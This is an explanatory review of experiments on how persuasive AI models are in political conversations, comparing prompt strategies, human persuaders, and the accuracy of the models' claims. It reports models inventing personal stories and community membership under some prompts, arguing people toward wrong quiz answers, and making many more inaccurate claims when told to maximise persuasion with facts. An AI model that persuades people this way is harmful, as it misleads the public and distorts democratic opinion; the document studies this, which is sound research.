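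- With the norms prompt, the model shows that other people support the stance, especially people in the user's own community and respected public figures. It also emphasises that support is growing. The underlying theory is that people take their cues from what others do and approve of.
- With the moral reframing prompt, the model finds out which moral values matter to the person, such as fairness or loyalty, and presents the stance as a way to uphold them. Psychologists developed the technique for persuasion across political divides, where speakers tend to appeal to their own values and not their listeners'.
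- With the debate prompt, the model offers "knock-down arguments" and rebuts every objection. It can draw on 13 rhetorical elements, ranging from cost-benefit analysis to appeals to national greatness. The researchers compiled the elements from transcripts of debates in the UK Parliament.
- With the mega prompt, the model receives descriptions of all six strategies above and mixes or switches between them as it sees fit.
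- With the basic prompt, the model is simply to be as persuasive as it can.

The strategies overlap. Deep canvassing allows for evidence later in the conversation, the storytelling prompt includes an instruction to use relevant facts within the story, and the norms prompt includes one to give statistics on local support. The experiments therefore compare different emphases, and no group of participants talked with a model that had to avoid facts. The information prompt also combines instructions about novelty, clarity, authority and rebuttal, so randomisation can identify their combined effect but not the effect of each instruction.

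To check whether the models followed their prompts, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o read a random sample of 1,000 persuasive conversations and rate from 0 to 100 how strongly each strategy was present, using the exact wording of the prompts as a guide. For every prompt, the strategy in the prompt received the highest average rating. No human raters confirmed these scores, and the researchers advise readers to "hold these specific estimates lightly", because having one AI evaluate another risks circularity. GPT-4o had also conducted about half of the study's persuasive conversations, so it was often rating its own. The check makes it unlikely that the models ignored their prompts, but it is weaker evidence of how well they used each strategy, since a model can ask open questions and still respond poorly to the answers.

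### Facts first, listening last

The table shows how many points each prompt added to or subtracted from the basic prompt's effect. The pooled figure is an average across the four datasets, with more weight given to more precise estimates.

| Prompt | Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) | Experiment 1, first conversation | Experiment 1, second conversation | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
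| Information | +2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) | +1.41 | +2.65 | +2.05 | +2.81 |
| Mega | +1.37 (0.92 to 1.81) | +1.29 | +0.86 | +1.73 | +1.87 |
| Debate | +1.26 (0.81 to 1.71) | +1.97 | +1.11 | +0.72 | +1.16 |
| Norms | +0.04 (−0.41 to 0.49) | +0.54 | +0.21 | +0.32 | −0.91 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 (−0.47 to 0.43) | −0.64 | +0.75 | +0.32 | −0.80 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 (−1.23 to −0.33) | −0.53 | −0.25 | −0.77 | −1.82 |
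| Deep canvassing | −1.53 (−1.97 to −1.09) | −1.51 | −0.68 | −0.69 | −3.47 |

Three prompts beat the basic one, two made no detectable difference, and two did worse. On average, the seven longer prompts added only about 0.4 points, so a detailed strategy helps little unless it is the right one. The results also changed little when the researchers filled in dropouts' missing ratings with their earlier ones, with the gain from the information prompt falling only from 2.29 points to 2.20.

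Compared with the control group, conversations with the information prompt had a persuasive effect of 10.60 points and those with the basic prompt 8.34. The first effect is 27% larger, which is the study's headline figure. (The difference of 2.26 points is slightly smaller than the 2.29 in the table because the researchers averaged over the datasets separately for each comparison.) The information prompt was the best of the seven, and the 27% is an average over all the models, some of which gained considerably more.

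The mega prompt contains the full instructions for using information, yet it gained 0.9 points less than the information prompt alone. When the models were free to choose, they did not use the approach that worked best. The same was true with the basic prompt, which specifies no approach. Safety tests that only tell a model to be as persuasive as possible will therefore tend to underestimate how persuasive it can be with better instructions.

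### How stable is the ranking?

In the first conversation of experiment 1, the debate prompt gained 0.56 points more than the information prompt. That gap is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 0.48, so it could easily be chance. But the information prompt may also have helped less in the first conversation, where it gained 1.41 points, than in the second, where it gained 2.65. That difference is about two standard errors. The second conversation covered far more issues and used only GPT-4o. Either change could have made facts more useful, and the data don't separate their effects.

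The information prompt ranked first in the other three datasets. In experiment 2, about 70% of the conversations in this comparison were with Llama models, and the prompt still added about 2 points, so the benefit is unlikely to be limited to proprietary models.

The drop for deep canvassing in experiment 3 is too large to be chance. The prompt reduced persuasion by about 0.7 points in each of the two preceding datasets and by 3.5 points in experiment 3, where all the models were proprietary. One possible explanation is that spending the first turns on questions reduces persuasion more when a model has stronger arguments, but the experiments don't test this directly.

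A strategy that keeps people talking for longer does not necessarily persuade them more. In every dataset, participants wrote the most messages on average when the model used deep canvassing and the fewest when it used debate. In experiment 3, they wrote between six and seven messages in a deep canvassing conversation and about five in a debate, yet debate moved them 4.6 points further.

### Strategies made for humans

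The UK results favour the view that facts and evidence can persuade people even when they conflict with a person's identity, although all the persuaders were machines. Researchers on political persuasion have long disagreed about this. According to theories of politically motivated reasoning, people defend the views of their own group and discount facts that threaten them, so a persuader should do better by appealing to identity, values and feelings.

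Hackenburg and colleagues stress that deep canvassing and storytelling persuaded less "as implemented by the LLMs in our context", which does not show that these strategies are less effective in general. They suggest that psychological strategies may be at a particular disadvantage when an AI model uses them, for example because people perceive it as less empathetic than a human.

The wording of the prompts strengthens this caveat. The storytelling prompt calls for "authentic personal experiences" and a story about "someone you spoke to recently ONLINE not in person". A model that has not spoken to such a person can only make one up. The norms prompt has the model establish "shared community membership", which a language model doesn't have. Participants had read a consent form explaining that they might talk with an AI model, so some of them probably discounted these claims. Facts depend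 less on who presents them, so a statistic on hospital waiting times can be just as relevant when it comes from a machine.

Deep canvassing may also do worse because of when the researchers measured opinions. The 2016 door-to-door experiment measured lasting changes in attitudes, whereas the comparison of prompts uses ratings from immediately after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues report GPT-4o's effects a month later without splitting them by prompt, so the information prompt's immediate lead could shrink or grow over time.

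Language models are useful for testing theories of persuasion. Researchers can assign a strategy at random and have the same model apply it thousands of times, which would be hard to arrange with human canvassers. Argyle and colleagues also used models this way in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (*PNAS*, 2025). Hackenburg and colleagues contrast their results with those of this smaller study, which did not find the clear advantage of conversations over static messages seen in the UK experiments.

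Because of this disagreement, it is unclear how far the ranking of prompts applies beyond conversation. In the UK experiments, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 wrote the static messages without any of the seven strategies, so the experiments did not test whether the information prompt would also make a 200-word text more persuasive. Deep canvassing would presumably do even worse in a static message than in conversation, because it depends on the other person's answers.

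The best strategy could also differ when the aim is to get people to act. Signing a petition takes more commitment than moving a slider to report an opinion, and facts that shift opinions may not persuade people to sign. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested eight theory-driven strategies in two studies with 14,779 UK adults. Models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to persuade them to support one of eight causes, for instance by signing a real petition with their name and email address or by donating money. The conversations had sizeable effects on what people did.

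### Some models gain more than others

The prompt effects above are averages over many models. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared the information prompt with the other seven prompts taken together for four proprietary models. The table gives persuasive effects in points and includes conversations with and without the reward model.

| Experiment | Model | Other seven prompts | Information prompt | Difference |
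|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.24 | 9.94 | 1.70 |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | 11.02 | 14.74 | 3.72 |
| 3 | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.52 | 10.37 | 1.85 |
| 3 | GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.84 | 15.37 | 3.53 |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | 10.49 | 15.51 | 5.02 |
| 3 | Grok-3 | 9.00 | 11.81 | 2.81 |

These differences cannot be compared directly with the 2.29 points above, because the comparison group now includes weak prompts such as deep canvassing. In experiment 3, the other seven prompts together did about 0.6 points worse than the basic prompt.

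The information prompt increased GPT-4.5's persuasive effect the most. In experiment 3, it raised that effect by 48%, compared with 22% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Measured in points, GPT-4.5's gain was 3.15 larger (95% confidence interval 1.35 to 4.94). In experiment 2, the estimated difference was 2.53 points, but that experiment had far fewer conversations with these models and the interval includes zero (−0.84 to 5.91).

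The evidence for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o is weaker. It gained 1.71 points more than the August version (−0.04 to 3.47). This difference is reported as statistically significant at the 5% level in the study's methods section, but the p-value in the supplement is 0.056, just above the threshold. For Grok-3, the extra gain was 0.95 points (−1.41 to 3.31), which is compatible with no difference.

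Model size does not explain this pattern well. Grok-3 has the highest estimated compute of the four, but its gain can't be distinguished from that of the older GPT-4o. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be equally large, yet the newer one appears to have gained about twice as much. Post-training probably affects how well a model uses an instruction to present facts. GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o also increased their number of factual claims more than the older GPT-4o did, and their accuracy dropped more.

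Models respond differently to prompts, so the prompt can change which model is most persuasive. GPT-4.5 was 1.35 points behind the March 2025 version of GPT-4o with the other prompts, but level with it or slightly ahead with the information prompt. Model rankings from experiments that use one prompt, or average over several, may therefore not hold for a different prompt.

A good prompt can make up for a weaker model. With the information prompt, the older GPT-4o reached 10.37 points, about the same as GPT-4.5 without it, although GPT-4.5 has an estimated five and a half times the compute. But the owner of the stronger model can use the same prompt, and when both models had it, GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o grew from 2.0 points to 5.1.

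### Converting a prompt into compute

How much larger would a model have to be to gain as much as it does from the information prompt? The line fitted to all the models rises by 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in compute, so the required multiple $k$ follows from

$$1.59 \times \log_{10} k = 2.29, \qquad k = 10^{2.29/1.59} \approx 28.$$

On this calculation, replacing the basic prompt with the information prompt is worth as much as 28 times the pre-training compute. The number is very sensitive to the slope, because the slope sits in the exponent:

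| Slope used (points per tenfold compute) | Compute multiple equal to 2.29 points |
|---|---|
| 2.13 (upper end of the interval) | about 12 |
| 1.83 (chat-tuned models only) | about 18 |
| 1.59 (all models) | about 28 |
| 1.07 (lower end of the interval) | about 140 |
| 0.32 (developer post-trained models only) | about 14 million |

When the slope is close to zero, almost any gain corresponds to an enormous multiple of compute, so the figure of 14 million in the last row is not an informative estimate of how much more compute would match the effect of a prompt.

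Even the more reasonable figures are only illustrative. The calculation assumes that the line stays straight, although the chat-tuned models show signs of flattening, and that the prompt effect is the same for every model. Converting each model's gain in experiment 3 separately, at a slope of 1.59, gives about 15 times the compute for the older GPT-4o's 1.85 points and about 1,400 times for GPT-4.5's 5.02 points. The calculation does show that, near the frontier, changing the prompt can have as much effect as a very large increase in scale.

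Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) put this more strongly in a press release about the study, *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, writing that fine-tuning and prompting "matter more than scale" and that model size plays only a modest role. Whether prompting matters more than size depends on which models one compares. The 7.5-point gap between the smallest and largest chat-tuned models is larger than the gap between the best and worst prompts, which was 3.8 points in the pooled results and 6.3 in experiment 3.

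The two ranges are hard to compare because they depend on which models and prompts the researchers chose. Without the three smallest models, the range across sizes would have been only about 4 points, and a more effective ninth prompt might have widened the range across prompts. It makes more sense to compare the options of someone who wants to persuade people. If they already have Qwen1.5-32B, moving to Llama3-405B adds only 1.35 points, less than the average gain from the information prompt. If they have only Qwen1.5-0.5B, a larger model is more promising, because even the full 2.29 points would leave them well below Qwen1.5-7B with an average prompt.

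## Whether the information itself does the persuading

The information prompt makes language models more persuasive. In the UK study, models also tended to be more persuasive in conditions where they made more fact-checkable claims. Both findings suggest that the facts themselves change people's minds. Randomisation supports only part of this conclusion, because the researchers randomised the prompt but not the number of claims, which depended on what each model wrote and how each conversation went.

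Randomly assigning prompts can show whether asking a model for facts makes it more persuasive, but not how much of the effect comes from the facts themselves. Such a prompt may also make the model's replies longer, more confident or more expert in tone, and any of these changes could move opinions.

### What else changes along with the facts

The table lists the main rival explanations and, for each, an experiment that would separate it from the effect of the information.

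| Rival explanation | Why a call for facts could bring it about | Experiment that would separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Presenting evidence takes words, and longer replies hold people's attention for longer | Replies of equal length with different numbers of facts |
| Confidence | Statistics leave less room for "maybe" and "in my opinion" | The same facts in hesitant and in confident wording |
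| Apparent expertise | Many figures can make a case look strong to someone who doesn't weigh any of them | True facts that have no bearing on the issue |
| Trust in machines | People may expect a computer to be objective | The same replies from a supposed human |
| Reasoning | The information prompt also calls for logic and rebuttal | Reasoned arguments without outside facts |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, but it matters which one contributes most. If length were the main cause, a model could persuade people with padding, and counting its claims would be a poor way to predict its persuasiveness.

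### Taking the facts away

A more direct test is to forbid a model to use facts and measure how persuasive it still is. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) did this in two of the three election campaigns they studied in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Their experiments involved 2,306 people before the 2024 US presidential election, 1,530 before the 2025 Canadian federal election and 2,118 before the 2025 Polish presidential election.

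Participants rated on a scale from 0 to 100 which of the two leading candidates they preferred. They also picked the issue that mattered most to them and explained their views on it in writing. In the US, about half picked a personal quality of the candidates instead. They then had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random, and rated their preference again. The chatbot received their first rating and their reasons, and its standard prompt included instructions to be positive, respectful and "fact-based". According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

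These experiments had no untreated control group. Lin and colleagues measured the gap between people who had talked with opposing chatbots. A gap of 10 points means each chatbot moved people by roughly 5, so the effects look larger than they would on the UK study's measure.

| Election | Gap with the standard prompt (95% confidence interval) | Gap without facts | Change (95% confidence interval) |
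|---|---|---|---|
| US | 2.98 (2.13 to 3.83) | no such condition | – |
| Canada | 10.05 (7.52 to 12.57) | 4.17 | −5.88 (−9.31 to −2.46) |
| Poland | 9.94 (6.68 to 13.20) | 2.20 | −7.74 (−11.77 to −3.71) |

The US figure leaves out 65 people who failed an attention check. In Canada and Poland, some participants talked with a chatbot whose prompt told it not to use facts. One chatbot compared Mark Carney to a captain steering a ship through rough water and to a gardener tending the economy. Prohibiting facts reduced the gap by 59% in Canada and 78% in Poland.

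Politeness and tailoring can't explain this drop, because the prompts asked for both in replies with facts and in replies without them. Length is also an unlikely explanation, because the published sample replies without facts are about 200 words long, as are the samples with facts from the US experiment. However, there are too few samples to establish an average.

The Polish experiment also tested a chatbot that could not tailor its replies to the person, which shrank the gap by 1.6 points, and a prompt that gave no advice about tone or strategy, which shrank it by 1.8 points. Neither change is statistically significant. Both intervals include reductions of about 6 points, but the estimated reduction from banning facts was more than four times as large as either estimate.

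However, the prompt that banned facts also prohibited "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations" and any other strategy based on reasons, and it no longer asked the chatbot to answer objections. Lin and colleagues had two language models classify the strategies in the conversations. Under this prompt, the chatbots used less evidence, rebutted fewer objections in advance and did less to make people think the question through. The experiments therefore show that facts and reasoning together matter, but they don't separate the effect of one from the other. Some of the drop in persuasion may also come from evasiveness, since a voter who asks about tax policy and hears about gardening may think the candidate has no good answer.

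The ban was also incomplete. Lin and colleagues report accuracy scores for the conversations under the ban, so the chatbots must still have made some checkable statements. A complete ban might have reduced the gap further.

The results for voting intentions are less consistent. In Canada, the chatbot for Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people intending to vote for him by 9.8 percentage points, compared with the chatbot for Carney. When the chatbots were banned from using facts, the difference was 2.9 points. The ban also reduced the corresponding effect for Carney, from 8.4 points to 4.4, but this change could be due to chance. In Poland, the ban made no statistically significant difference to first-round voting intentions for either candidate. A yes-or-no outcome is less sensitive than a 100-point scale, so these experiments may have been too small to detect such changes.

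*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the manuscript that *Nature*'s referees first assessed, covered only the US election and a Massachusetts ballot measure. One referee objected that its evidence on strategies was only correlational and asked for an experiment that assigned strategies at random. The Canadian and Polish experiments in the published version do this, so they provide stronger evidence than an analysis of which strategies appeared in successful conversations.

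### Conspiracy theories

Facts should be least effective against beliefs that people hold for emotional reasons, and psychologists have often described conspiracy beliefs this way. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to correct these beliefs had failed because the evidence was too weak or too general. For example, a believer who cites a particular detail about the moon landings will not learn much from a general statement that they were real.

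In "Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI" (Costello et al., 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded with evidence tailored to each person. Their belief fell by about 20% and was still lower two months later. This reduction is relative, so someone who started at 80 on a 100-point belief scale would end at 64.

This result alone doesn't show that the evidence was responsible, since participants also had a patient and attentive conversation. The follow-up *Just the facts* therefore compared eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4 in 1,297 participants. Belief fell in most versions, so the effect can't depend on every feature of the original conversation. The Canadian and Polish experiments test more directly whether substance is necessary.

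One referee of the election study suggested that people may change their views more because they perceive an AI model as more objective than a human. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports another experiment, with 955 participants, in which talking to an AI reduced these beliefs even when people perceived it as human. Believing that AI is more objective is therefore not necessary for the effect, though it could still add to it.

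### Do people resist unwelcome facts?

These results are relevant to the dispute over motivated reasoning, the view that people discount facts that threaten their group or identity. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* explains that, on this view, facts should hardly ever change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories, because at some level they want to believe.

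Alexander Coppock defends a version of the rival informational view in *Persuasion in Parallel*: people treat facts as evidence and move towards them. This resembles Bayes' rule, the mathematical rule for updating a belief in the light of new evidence. Suppose someone's opinion on the 0–100 scale is $m$ and rests on $n$ pieces of evidence. They then learn $k$ new pieces that on average support an opinion of $x$. If all the evidence is equally reliable, and under standard assumptions about random error, Bayes' rule gives a weighted average:

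$$\text{new opinion} = \frac{n \times m + k \times x}{n + k}.$$

Here are three invented people who each hear four new facts that support an opinion of 80:

| Person | Opinion before | Evidence already known | Opinion after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40 | 4 pieces | 60 | +20 |
| Ben | 40 | 36 pieces | 44 | +4 |
| Cara | 20 | 4 pieces | 50 | +30 |

All three move towards the evidence. Ben moves least because he already knows a lot, and Cara moves most because she started furthest away. Each additional fact has less effect, so four more of the same kind would move Ann only from 60 to about 67. If Cara reasons to protect her identity, she will instead discount the facts and stay near 20, or argue against them and end up lower.

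In the UK study, people who initially disagreed moved further than average. In the US election experiment, Lin and colleagues found that the chatbots changed candidate preferences mostly among people who had favoured the other candidate. Both results look like Cara's 30 points rather than a backlash, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because people who already agree have little room to move.

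The ban on facts avoids this problem. It reduced the chatbots' persuasive effect by more than half, but the reduction should have been small if people ignored unwelcome facts.

The informational view also predicts that people who know less will change their views more. In their 2026 comparison of AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead was 7.0 points among people with less prior knowledge of the issue and 5.4 among those with more. This fits the prediction, although it measures the AI's lead over humans, not its whole effect. The difference between countries also fits, with a gap of 3 points in the US, where voters already knew a great deal about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, and about 10 in Canada and Poland. But partisan identity is also unusually strong in a US presidential election, so motivated reasoning can explain the same pattern, and the experiments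 differed in other ways too.

Defenders of motivated reasoning have several good replies:

- A 20% reduction leaves most of a belief in place. The psychologist Robbie Sutton, whom Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* quotes, accepts that the conspiracy study is an important step but denies that it overturns psychological theories. The needs that drew people to the theory remain, he argues, and most participants still believed it.
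- People can protect their views by choosing what to read. Paid participants had to listen to a persuader that many would otherwise have avoided, so the experiments could not detect this kind of resistance.
- The chatbots were polite and often began by acknowledging the person's view. This may have made people less defensive and more willing to consider the facts. The ban shows that politeness without substance achieves little, but not that facts would work as well without the politeness.
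- Most of the effect on political opinions fades over the following months. People may simply forget the facts, but they may also return to the views of their friends and party.

The two theories are also hard to separate in principle. A Bayesian who thinks a chatbot selects its facts dishonestly should discount them, and to an observer this looks like motivated resistance. The evidence rules out a strong version of motivated reasoning, in which unwelcome facts have no effect or usually backfire. It does not rule out a weaker version, in which people accept such facts more reluctantly than welcome ones.

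Even if people respond to information as the Bayesian model describes, they may not end up with better opinions. In the formula, a false claim that sounds reliable moves Ann as far as a true one, and so does a one-sided selection of true claims. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the UK and election studies in *Science*, Argyle describes a democratic ideal in which the better argument wins. She points out that this requires people to have reliable information about many positions. A chatbot instructed to argue for one side gives them information about only that side.

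### Persuading someone before a human can

If information does the persuading, AI models should have a large advantage over humans in written conversation, because they can write it out much faster than even a skilled debater who already knows the relevant facts. Earlier comparisons are inconclusive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which AI-written messages did at least as well as human ones and others in which they did worse, but many of these studies did not pay the human persuaders for success.

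In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people, of whom 888 took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone, some chatted with a human persuader and some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

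Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer a human persuader argued for 59.9% of the time, a difference of 7.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 10.6). Claude's lead was 3.5 points when it argued for the correct answer and 10.3 when it argued for the wrong one. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 found no significant overall lead for the model, but it compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment.

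Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14. Liu and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of Claude's lead came from length and how much from style. Only maximizers, words such as "absolutely" and "completely", explained a statistically significant part of it, so they suggest that Claude may have won partly by sounding confident. In their fullest model, maximizers account for 1.4 percentage points of the lead (0.7 to 2.7). The estimate for length is larger but much less certain, at 4.8 points (−1.4 to 10.9), so the analysis doesn't show that length is unimportant. The confidence explanation also fits DeepSeek poorly, since it used more maximizers than Claude but was less persuasive.

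This analysis was exploratory and didn't count factual claims, so it can't test the information account directly. A later result from the same experiment is more informative. Claude's lead started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about 1 point with each question, mostly because people followed it to wrong answers less often. After quiz takers had been nearly certain that Claude was arguing for a wrong answer, they followed it 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. A Bayesian would also discount a source that had proved unreliable. Oddly, quiz takers did not become more sceptical of human persuaders after the same experience.

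### Debaters and canvassers

The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues gave human persuaders a much better chance. In total, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations with AI models or human persuaders. The table compares the models with four groups of humans. It uses a pooled analysis of three experiments, which estimated the AI's own effect at about 12.9 points.

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead in points (95% confidence interval) |
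|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The tournament had 1,154 entrants. The debaters, who included four world champions, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and the best persuader among them could win £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters later returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After coaching, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (−0.5 to 2.5), which could be chance.

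The researchers then slowed the AI down and shortened its messages. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. In a randomly assigned condition, it wrote about 55 words and took about 92 seconds, close to the debaters' usual pace. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5), and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). People talked with the slower AI for just as many turns, so it didn't lose its lead because they left the conversation sooner.

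This experiment shows that the AI's lead depends on how much it can write and how fast. The AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed, but the number of words and the waiting time changed too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of facts.

Hackenburg and colleagues give two more pieces of evidence that the claims matter most. Slowing the AI lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered enjoyment and the feeling of being understood by only 6 or 7. And when a statistical model included both the number of words and the number of claims, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. Confident wording did not explain the AI's lead in this study, since the AI used fewer maximizers (words such as "completely") than the humans, and adjusting for confident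 and hesitant wording did not reduce its lead.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI and human persuaders no longer differed significantly in persuasive effect. But full-speed AI and humans differed so much in their average number of claims that this adjustment relies heavily on the logarithmic curve having the right shape.

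The coached debaters do not fit this account well. Their 54% increase amounted to 1.6 extra claims, which implies that they went from about 3 claims per conversation to about 4.6. The slowed AI made 12 and was no more persuasive. If the fall from 37 claims to 12 caused the whole loss of 4.2 points, the same logarithmic relationship predicts that persuaders with 4.6 claims should do worse than the slowed AI by

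$$4.2 \times \frac{\ln(12/4.6)}{\ln(37/12)} \approx 3.6 \text{ points.}$$

The measured difference was zero, and 3.6 lies well outside its confidence interval, so the number of claims can't be the only thing that matters, even though it predicts persuasion well. The debaters may have chosen better facts or used them more skilfully. Or slowing down may have made the AI less persuasive partly for reasons other than the missing claims, such as shorter explanations or the long wait between messages.

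The setting also favoured the AI. To keep out AI-written text, the platform blocked copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with prepared answers could send information much faster. Voice conversations might also reduce the AI's advantage.

### Why more claims would persuade more

The experiments with and without facts, together with the slowed AI, make it likely that substantive content causes much of the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues describe three ways that making more claims could persuade people. Each claim may add a little evidence, as in the Bayesian example. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without thinking much about any of them.

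The relevance of the facts could help distinguish these possibilities. Facts that have nothing to do with the issue should be useless as evidence, but they might still make the persuader look well informed. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Pennycook said that the conspiracy study shows how much evidence matters, provided it relates to what people actually believe. If he is right, a large number of facts isn't enough. An experiment that varied the number and relevance of the facts while holding length and speed constant would test this more directly than the slowed AI does.

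Psychologists expect opinions to fade faster when people adopt them without much thought. If the AI had persuaded people by overwhelming them with claims, its effect should have faded faster than that of human persuaders. After five to ten months, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'. These estimates are imprecise, but there is no sign in them that the AI's effect was unusually superficial.

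Information may influence people's actions less than their opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues note that in earlier experiments on political action, conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to act. In their fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves. It raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a control conversation, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. But participants also rated the AI higher for stirring their emotions, securing small commitments and helping them plan what to do, with the largest difference on planning. These ratings may partly reflect a general impression of having been convinced, so we can't tell from them which of these strategies led people to give.

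## What happens to accuracy when models persuade more

The UK study counted all fact-checkable claims, including false ones such as invented statistics, so a model that persuades by making more claims might also mislead people more. To find out, Hackenburg and colleagues rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims the models made.

### Checking 466,769 claims

GPT-4o did most of the fact-checking. One version listed the checkable claims in every message, skipping common knowledge and adding any context a claim needed to make sense on its own, such as the country or year. A second version, which can search the web, then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate) and gave a short explanation with sources. A claim counted as accurate if it scored above 50.

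The mean score was 77, and 81% of the claims scored above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate. A claim that is only partly right might score 60, which lowers the mean but still counts as accurate.

Two professional fact-checkers also scored 198 of the messages. The average of their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at r = 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.88), where 1 is a perfect correlation. The fact-checkers' scores correlated with each other at only 0.67, so GPT-4o agreed with them about as closely as one could hope.

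This check has limits, however. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but accuracy fell most in other models. The researchers also picked messages spread evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than among ordinary messages, most of which score well. And the correlation could still be high if the rater were consistently too strict or too lenient. The ratings are therefore more trustworthy for comparing conditions than for estimating how much of what the models claimed was true.

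Using GPT-4o to rate GPT-4o is another weakness, because a rater that makes the same errors as the model it is rating will mark false claims as accurate. This may have raised the score of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had the highest share of accurate claims in two of the three experiments. But a bias towards OpenAI's models can't explain why GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored poorly, since OpenAI made both.

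The rater may also have marked down true claims because its search missed them. Its instructions did not include an option for "unable to verify", so it had to score even recent or obscure facts that it could not find, and any score of 50 or below counts as inaccurate. The rating took place between April and mid-May 2025, up to five months after the first conversations, so some correct figures may have gone out of date. A prompt that asks for new information probably produces more claims that are hard to check, which could explain part of the accuracy that models seem to lose under such a prompt.

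Accuracy ratings also shifted between experiments. Without any training for persuasion, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had 80% of its claims rated accurate in experiment 2 and 89% in experiment 3, while GPT-4.5, also without such training, went from 70% to 81%. Both experiments used the same 697 issues and nothing obvious explains the difference, so comparisons of accuracy are safest within a single experiment.

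### The cost of asking for facts

The information prompt made models the most persuasive but also less accurate. The table compares it with the other seven prompts combined. In each cell, the first number is for the other prompts and the second is for the information prompt.

| Experiment | Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Inaccurate claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
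| 2 | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.8 → 11.6 | 82% → 73% | 0.5 → 3.1 |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | 8.0 → 21.2 | 70% → 56% | 2.3 → 9.4 |
| 3 | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 0.3 → 1.7 |
| 3 | GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 2.0 → 10.5 |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 1.5 → 6.2 |
| 3 | Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 3.5 → 19.4 |

The last column multiplies the number of claims by the share that were inaccurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o with the information prompt, this gives

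$$27.8 \times (1 - 0.621) \approx 10.5 \text{ inaccurate claims.}$$

These products are approximate because the study averages accuracy over conversations, not claims. If the conversations with the most claims were also the least accurate, the real numbers are somewhat higher.

The fall in the percentage of accurate claims understates how many more inaccurate claims people hear. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims falls by 16 percentage points, but the number of inaccurate claims per conversation rises fivefold. The number of accurate claims also rises, from about 7 to 17.

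The claims a model adds under the information prompt seem to be less accurate than the ones it makes anyway. With this prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o makes about 18 more claims per conversation, and 8 or 9 of them (46%) are inaccurate, compared with 22% of its claims under the other prompts. The inaccurate share of the additional claims is 72% for Grok-3, but only about 18% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in experiment 3.

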